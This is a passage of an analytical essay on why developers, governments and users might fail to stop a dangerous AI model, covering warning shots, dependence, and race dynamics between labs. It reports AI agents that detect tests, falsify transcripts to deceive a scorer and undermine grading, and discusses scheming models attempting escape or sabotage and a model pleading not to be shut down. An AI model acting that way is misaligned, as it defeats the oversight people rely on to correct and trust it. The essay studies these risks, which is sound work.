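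This is already a practical problem. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's announcement carried by AAP, warns that models can alter their behaviour between testing and deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #185*, writing that OpenAI's Astra will not cheat where it would expect to be caught. The ExploitGym agents did something similar, though clumsily, when they read the paper describing the test, concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts, and began to falsify them.

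If a model can recognise tests, it is also harder to check whether a test is contrived. Researchers usually check by rewriting the prompt. If the bad behaviour then disappears, the old prompt may have caused it, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Evidence from real use, or from tools that read a model's internal activity, is therefore more useful than repeating the same test.

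### Whether catching an escape attempt would be enough

Redwood Research studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", under which a developer stops using any model it catches trying to escape. Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, has argued since 2024 that developers might not even do this.

Shlegeris develops the point in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, where a schemer is a model that hides its real aims in order to gain power. A company might keep running a known schemer for a bad reason, such as putting its own interests first, but a responsible company might also do so if the model's work greatly reduced the danger from other companies' AI. Shlegeris also thinks the extra risk could be modest, because engineers can patch the vulnerability behind each attempt they catch and use the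 attempt as an example to train a detector. Shlegeris suspects that a developer who kept its existing controls and learned from each attempt would run only one to five times the risk it had already run before the first catch.

That estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends on continuing to catch the attempts, since engineers can't learn from the ones they miss. The estimate also applies best to single, blatant acts, such as trying to launch an unauthorised copy. Shlegeris finds it much more confusing to reason about a model that does slight damage over thousands of tasks, such as by writing code that is a little less secure than it should be. No single act would prove anything, and a defender of the model could attribute them all to one innocent cause.

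Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are pessimistic for other reasons. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the first warning signs are the least worrying. A model's first escape attempts are rare, incompetent and made in a laboratory, so when a later model tries harder, it is no longer news. Developers have an incentive to play down each sign, even to themselves, so experts never agree on what any one of them means. A disaster big enough to end the argument would probably come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI for defence.

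Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a precedent. They think even a remote chance that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts could not rule out a leak, yet such research largely continued. The comparison is a good one because stopping an AI could also mean giving up something valuable before the cause of the harm is proven. But most people knew little about virus research, whereas a company attacked by an AI would have a strong reason to publicise the attack.

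### The case that a warning shot would change minds

Governments often react to events but rarely act on forecasts. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats this as a reason for hope, because after an incident governments are asked to respond to a demonstrated failure instead of a hypothetical danger, and it becomes possible to discuss pauses and limits on deployment. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Within a year the US Congress had passed a major education act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. Sputnik shows that a shock can make institutions act quickly, but it led them to spend more and go faster, whereas a shutdown would require people to give something up.

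July 2026 provided a better test. Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, in Astral Codex Ten, concludes that most people won't accept an obvious problem until it happens, but do start paying attention then, which should give humanity "a few extra chances". There is evidence for this. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused training. In the same month, nearly 1,400 technology employees, including the chief executive of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for a slower pace of development. By August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI it might have broken the law, and a Democratic congressman was calling the situation an emergency.

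The investigation also changed the view of Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. She had assumed that the agents were trying to get an answer key. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that they already had a way to work out the answers and were trying to undermine the scorer. She now considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. But she fears that it may be the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up the problem.

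Others drew different lessons. According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited harm as a reason to worry less. Alexander compares this to deciding that a hurricane is mild because its outermost cloud brought only light rain. Hugging Face's chief executive promoted the incident as a victory for openly available models, because his company had used one to analyse the attack. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicted this sort of confusion and recommends explaining the danger to the public before an incident happens.

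The optimists have the stronger argument about whether people would pay attention to a warning sign. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that AI might show no unambiguously alarming behaviour while it was still weak enough to be safe, but the Hugging Face attack came close to being an example of such behaviour. It is much less certain that attention leads to a shutdown. The letter asked for preparations, and the model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype, so shutting it down would not have lost its developer any customers.

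### How much proof a stop requires

People who oppose a shutdown may doubt the facts, or they may accept the facts but want more proof before acting. These positions are easy to confuse because "we don't know enough yet" can express either. In the table above, society and the company agree at every stage about the chance of disaster, but they act differently after one alarm. Better evidence about the alarm would not necessarily change that. Shlegeris's responsible company is an extreme case, since it has no doubt that its model is scheming and keeps running it anyway.

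One way to find out why someone opposes a shutdown is to ask what result would change their mind. An executive who would stop if the same behaviour appeared in a properly isolated environment has a factual doubt, and engineers can run that test. An executive who would carry on even after that result is applying a higher standard of proof or considering different losses.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it leaves open how much evidence is enough. The answer depends partly on who has to provide the evidence. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had to prove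 that flying was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe.

A developer can decide what evidence would justify stopping before an incident occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out graded warning levels for loss of control, from normal operation up to a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep an AI in check. Attaching a response to each level in advance would make it harder to demand stronger evidence later. Shlegeris proposes something stricter as the minimum for a reasonable company. When the company first finds that a model in use has seriously tried to escape or sabotage research, it should disclose this and halt virtually all use of that model and of any other at least as capable. Even if the company believes it has found and fixed the cause, it should restart them only if independent experts judge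 that doing so is the best way to reduce risk. The burden of proof then falls on those who want to restart. Shlegeris guesses that companies running models they know are scheming won't be that responsible.

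## Economic and personal dependence on the system

A company may accept that its model is dangerous and still keep it running because stopping would cost too much. This cost, C in the stopping rule, usually grows the longer people use a system, because they keep adjusting their work to it.

Suppose an insurance company starts using a model to draft replies to claims. In the first month, stopping the model would cause a day of confusion, and staff could go back to writing the replies themselves the next morning. A year later, the company has stopped hiring claims writers, and its engineers have connected the model to the payment software, which calls it thousands of times a day with nobody watching. After three years, the people who knew the old procedure have left, the contract for the old software has lapsed, and the company has promised customers an answer within an hour, which people alone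 could not deliver. Stopping the model at that point would leave claims unpaid.

Developers raise money and build data centres based on expected sales, so a shutdown would hurt shareholders and lenders who may never have used the model. Governments can come to rely on the tax revenue and on the system itself. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used the Pentagon's main AI platform in its first five months, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. Individual use may also grow, since most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) planned to use language models more.

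Heavy use does not prove dependence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites experiments in which AI assistants raised the number of tasks that software developers completed by about a quarter. If nothing else had changed, taking the assistants away would cut the developers' output by a fifth, returning it to its original level. If the developers had become dependent, output could fall below that level because they could no longer work as they did before.

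The loss also depends on how much AI people have to give up. A firm that loses one model can often move to the same supplier's next model. If it loses the supplier, it has to find another, check the new supplier's security and sign a contract. If everyone had to stop using frontier AI at once, the work would go back to people or to older software.

### Replacing one model

Developers regularly withdraw valuable models. Anthropic retired every model in its Claude 3 series between October 2025 and April 2026. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how such retirements affect the applications that use the models. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched about 5,100 of them to official retirement notices.

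The repairs were usually small. In applications that simply sent text to a model and used the reply, which made up 78 percent of the sample, the median fix added six lines of code. Customised models were much harder to replace because developers had to redo the customisation on a new base model, and the median fix added 693 lines. Only 8 percent of the changes that named a new model switched to one from a different company.

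People made an estimated 82 percent of these small repairs after the model had been shut down, and only 9 percent of those late repairs came within a week. Two human reviewers classed 40 percent of the genuine late repairs as repairs to a working product. Some applications were hardly in use, so a late repair doesn't always mean that something broke. In 94 percent of cases programmers had to edit the source code, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. Some applications failed without anyone noticing, including one for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

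Longer notice made late moves much less common. When OpenAI gave a year's warning that it would close one of its programming interfaces, 13 percent of the moves came late, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic models retired on 60 to 114 days' notice. An emergency stop would come with no notice, so nearly everyone would probably be unprepared. Kim's sample consists of open-source projects, and a bank with engineers on call might react faster. But applications that already had software for switching between models moved no faster than the rest.

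Most users moved to a newer model from the same company. If a developer withdrew a model because of a fault in how it trains all its models, it might have to withdraw the replacement too.

### Losing one supplier

The first large test of losing an AI supplier came on 1 April 2023, when the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, less than five months after its launch. The authority lifted the ban in late April. Researchers compared the work of Italian programmers on GitHub with that of programmers in nearby countries.

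*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT using data on over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days of the ban, the chance that an Italian developer released a new version of some software fell by about half, then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time getting around the ban. However, releases are rare, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

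*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper and reached a different result with a larger sample. It covered over 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban. Experienced developers' overall output did not fall systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban began, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

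Four days may be too short to see the effect on projects that take weeks. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut coding output by 6.4 percent and developers' use of programming languages new to them by 8.4 percent. The effect was real but far from crippling, while GitHub's coding assistant Copilot and rival chatbots remained available throughout.

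Programmers used AI far more by 2025 and 2026, and outages offer a way to measure what they lose without it. Wu collected 5,868 incidents at 30 providers. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one of 17 model developers had a disruption affecting programmers in about one hour in seven.

Wu then looked at people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain separately records the release of new programs and the trades made by existing ones. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell by about a third. It was again down by a third two days later and seems to have rebounded the day after that. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15 percent, with a wide margin of error. Programs already running traded as usual, and trades that exploit price differences stayed within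 about 1 percent of their normal rate.

Those programs survived because no AI model takes part in the trading itself, where decisions must be made in milliseconds and a model takes seconds to reply. An outage does delay the traders' next product, since they depend on AI to build their software. The applications in Kim's study depend on AI to run, so retiring a model can break a product that customers are using. More companies will depend on AI to keep their products running as they put agents in charge of live work.

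An outage is also weak evidence of the effects of a long shutdown, because people expect the service to come back and can put work off until it does.

### The US government's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to drop Anthropic as a supplier permanently. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer, and Claude, its model, was the first on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Even as the department threatened to end the relationship, one official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

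On 27 February President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to remove the technology already built into military platforms, PBS reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026).

Within days, CBS News reported that the military had used Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). That use fell within the six months, so it did not break the order. A report in April was more awkward for the Pentagon, because Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Reuters could not immediately verify this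 (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

If the report is right, the department was adding a new Anthropic product while arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. Axios thought the government's cybersecurity needs were outweighing the feud. It was unclear what the NSA did with Mythos, but other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for exploitable weaknesses.

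Meanwhile the Pentagon was arranging replacements, and on 1 May it signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Staff were still reluctant to switch. Pentagon employees and contractors told Reuters they considered Anthropic's tools superior, ARY News reported. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September officials were describing a fast-tracked migration that would take all classified work off Anthropic by October.

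The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, just over seven months after the order and more than a month after its own deadline. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One was the company Palantir's data platform Maven, which used Claude to sort and analyse information. However, the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) states that nobody has explained the delay. It is also unclear whether the NSA gave up Mythos.

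Outside the Pentagon, the ban mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with dependence. In August a federal judge blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The administration was divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day a Pentagon official repeated that the company was still a risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). That same month Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer of Claude to federal agencies by one month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov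 deal for Claude by one month*).

The case is weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency. The government was punishing a supplier over contract terms, and nobody claimed that Claude was about to cause a disaster, so the Pentagon could take its time. Nobody switched a model off either, unlike in June 2026, when an American order took two Anthropic models offline. But the case is good evidence about how long an orderly replacement takes, even for a rich customer with several suppliers competing for its business. If Claude had carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, the total risk over those seven months would have been about 7 percent.

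### Working without any AI

Nobody has measured what would happen if a whole economy lost its frontier models. The nearest evidence is a study that only ten people completed, most of them students. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users in South Korea to avoid every service based on a language model for four working days and keep a diary.

The study's ten participants coped badly without language models. Some worked overtime, some accepted lower standards, and others postponed tasks until the study was over. All ten thought that using language models had held back their skills, and one junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and some found that colleagues gave better help than a chatbot.

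The study probably underestimates how disruptive a sudden shutdown would be. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. In a real shutdown, she could not choose the week or put off her work until the model came back.

People do not always lose skills by using AI, however. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. The workers kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Whether workers keep their skills may depend largely on whether they understand what the system is doing or just copy its answers.

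### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some people want a particular model even when a newer one can do the same work. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After many requests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as attached to the model, which had a flattering style.

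OpenAI (2026) explained that some of the subscribers who complained had needed more time to move creative work to another model, and had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company made later models friendlier and let users adjust the models' tone. In January 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

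The complaints delayed the withdrawal by six months, although OpenAI had a newer model ready. The company could easily give way in August because it had no urgent reason to remove GPT-4o, and keeping the model cost little and pleased paying users. Giving way would have been harder if OpenAI had withdrawn the model for being dangerous. But users who love a model may be the last to believe that it is dangerous, and critics had already complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable.

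Even the second withdrawal was only partial. Other companies could still use GPT-4o in their software through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If OpenAI had needed to stop the model from running, it would have had to disappoint those customers as well.

### Concern for the model itself

People may also be reluctant to switch a model off because doing so might wrong the model, a reason Sourbut anticipated. If an AI system has experiences or interests, any harm it suffers from a shutdown belongs in C alongside the losses to people.

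Even someone who takes seriously the possibility that a model's welfare matters has only a weak reason to oppose an emergency stop. The model's weights can stay in storage, and people can run it again if the alarm turns out to be false. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, as Kim notes. If being paused is a harm, it is surely a smaller one than being destroyed. Individual copies of a model also stop whenever they finish their work, so an objector would need to explain why an emergency stop is worse. And if a model suffers while it works, concern for its welfare is a reason to stop it.

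The concern could still slow a decision, particularly if people were already fond of the model and it asked them not to switch it off. Keeping the weights is also risky, because somebody could steal them or restart the model too early.

### Whether fallbacks keep the cost bounded

Dependence does not make it unthinkable to shut down a single model, since developers retire popular models several times a year. Competition limits what a customer can lose. Until a replacement is working, the customer loses roughly everything the model does, and after that only the difference in quality.

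Suppose a firm earns $1 million a day from a service that needs the model, and the model goes offline for 30 days. Without a fallback, the firm loses $30 million. If it can switch within three days to another model that earns 95 percent as much, it loses $3 million during the switch and $1.35 million over the remaining 27 days, for a total of $4.35 million. The fallback cuts the cost of stopping, C, to about a seventh, and the stopping threshold falls in proportion.

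That saving depends on the replacement being available and safe. Rivals may lack the spare chips to take on all of a large developer's customers at once. Suppliers can also fail together if they rent machines from the same cloud company. Wu traced 27 percent of the disruptions with a known cause to a cloud provider, though most status reports gave no cause. Older models are a fallback only while somebody still runs them, and Kim cites trackers showing that a model's typical life has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. If the danger is common to all frontier models, as the cheating found by the AI Security Institute seems to be, moving to a competitor achieves little. People would then face losing all frontier AI, and competition would not limit that loss.

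How quickly a user can switch to a fallback matters as much as whether one is available. If the firm in the example needed more than 30 days to switch, its fallback would save it nothing during the stop. The Pentagon had seven new suppliers under contract by May but was still using Claude in September.

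## Rivals who would carry on

Competition makes it easier for customers to give up a dangerous model, because another supplier can take over. But the developer that withdraws the model loses those customers to a rival, and some may never come back, so it loses market position as well as sales.

Competition can also make stopping less useful. If a rival is running or building a similar system, much of the danger remains after the first developer stops, so the stopping threshold is higher for a developer acting alone. A government could compensate that developer for its lost position, but this would not remove the danger from the rival's system.

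### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B run similar frontier models and suspect that both have the same fault. If both keep running, each developer earns $50 billion. If only one stops, it earns $10 billion from its other products and its rival earns $90 billion. If both stop, customers use older models and each developer earns $40 billion. A disaster would cost each of them $1 trillion, whichever model caused it. The chance of disaster is 2 percent if one model runs and 3 percent if both do.

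After subtracting the expected loss from disaster, the results for A and then B, in billions of dollars, are:

| | B stops | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 40, 40 | −10, 70 |
| **A keeps running** | 70, −10 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 70 by running and 40 by stopping. If B runs, A gets 20 by running and loses 10 by stopping. A should run in either case, and so should B, so they end up with 20 each when they could have had 40. A promise from B to stop doesn't help, because A does better by running even if it believes the promise. A fine of more than $30 billion for running would help, because each developer would then do better by stopping, whatever the other did.

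Now suppose the fault is three times as dangerous, so that the chance of disaster is 6 percent with one model running and 9 percent with both:

| | B stops | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 40, 40 | −50, 30 |
| **A keeps running** | 30, −50 | −40, −40 |

A now does better to stop if B stops, and to run if B runs. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Nobody has to fine A, but A needs a reason to believe that B will stop. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to stop.

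If the earnings are the same and two models are always 1.5 times as dangerous as one, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk from one model is between about 0.7 and 5 percent, and an assurance game when it is between 5 and 8 percent. Above 8 percent, each developer should stop even if the other carries on.

That last result holds only if A reduces the danger by stopping. If B's model alone were as likely to cause the disaster as both models together, A would never gain by stopping alone, however high the risk. The players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* are in roughly this position.

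### Which game fits

In both tables, each developer would rather both stopped than both ran. A company that supports a coordinated slowdown could therefore be in either game, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Determining which game a developer is in would require knowing what it would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

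At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an "enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did, which would make it an assurance game. But the answers did not commit either company to anything, and the need for enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma at least as well.

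Developers' behaviour would be better evidence of which game they are in. If one developer visibly held back a model for safety reasons and its rivals did the same, they would probably be in an assurance game. If the rivals used the delay to win its customers, a prisoner's dilemma would fit better. It would also help to know what kind of agreement companies would accept, because developers in an assurance game mainly need to verify that the others have stopped, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties.

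The developers may face different incentives because they disagree about the risk. If A's executives put the risk from a model at 6 percent and B's put it at 2 percent, B will keep its system running whatever A does. A expects this and will keep its own running too, so the less worried company decides the outcome for both.

### Models of a race

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety makes disaster less likely but slows the team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The main result is that each team has an incentive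 to cut safety to win, which pushes the others to cut theirs.

For example, suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8 and the other has 0.6, both know these numbers, and losing is as bad for them as a disaster. The second team can raise its score to 0.6 by giving up safety altogether. To stay ahead, the leader can have a safety level of at most about 0.2, the size of its lead. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, the more capable team wins, but the chance of disaster is about 80 percent.

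Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh qualify this finding in *Racing to Ruin*. Teams in the earlier model choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond to one another. In the newer model, two firms keep advancing their technology and can stop at any time. Continuing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the percentage gain in profit from continuing with the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month of development would raise its profits by 3 percent at a 2 percent risk, it continues. Once the gain is smaller than the risk, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

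Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The race does end, though it may go further than a monopolist would have gone.

Slow detection and distrust can each keep rival firms from stopping. A firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival finds out and responds, so it can become rational for both to race until disaster strikes. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who would never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would already prefer a joint stop, low trust always leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can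 do harm at intermediate trust, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop is tempted to let the rival stop first.

Knowing how far a rival has progressed can therefore have the opposite effect from knowing whether it has stopped. A developer that wants its rivals to stop should make it easy for them to see when it has stopped, even if it keeps its technical progress private.

Fudenberg and Koh's result applies better to a pause in development than to the shutdown of an AI system in use. In their model, all of the danger comes from developing the technology further, so a firm that stops development keeps earning from what it has already built. A developer that withdraws a working system gives up those earnings. Stopping is also permanent in their model, while a real developer could secretly start again.

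### What developers promised about pausing

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic revised the policy on 15 October 2024 and kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". These promises applied whether or not other developers took the same precautions.

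Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

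The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

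- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

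The second promise is what a developer in an assurance game would offer. But neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision open. However, if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, the chief executive cannot approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

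Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The change has a drawback in the game above, where a promise to stop is useful partly because it gives others confidence. If a company can withdraw a promise before it has been tested, its rivals have less reason to rely on the next one. But a promise that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was never worth much, and it may be better for everyone to know that in advance.

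OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A less careful rival can therefore lower the standard OpenAI has to meet, though not to the rival's own level.

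OpenAI has also pledged to pause development of any system that reaches the "critical" tier, its highest risk level, until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies including Amazon, Google and Samsung jointly agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement had no legal force and did not define the thresholds. Competitors who had not signed were also free to carry on.

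### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

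The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. By an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the count took company sizes from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signatories from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In an assurance game, the absence of one competitor can be enough to keep the others from stopping.

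OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI progress might become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. The endorsements suggest that the companies want the option of a joint slowdown, but they are weak evidence that either would use it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported that the two companies' statements after the summer's security incidents suggested they expected to continue development once they had improved their testing.

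Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger. But its vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or when to act.

One reason to ask the government for help is that competitors may not be allowed to make such an agreement on their own. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. An agreement to hold back better products could look like a cartel. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws nevertheless wanted the companies to act first. In a September statement released by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development.

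That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

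### The British argument against a kill switch

Governments can make the same argument as companies. In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposal for a legal power to switch off AI models in an emergency. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere".

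Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with no role in the government, made the argument more dramatically. He said that switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain, who would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built in the United States. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes both remarks from the BBC's report.

The argument that one country's shutdown would make no difference is convincing if the danger is a superintelligence in another country, but much weaker if the danger comes from using a faulty model in Britain. If an agent were deleting patient records in British hospitals, blocking it in Britain would protect those hospitals even if the same model kept running in France. The argument is also weaker for countries with more control over AI. The United States could stop many of the leading systems at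 their source, so it can't as easily make this argument.

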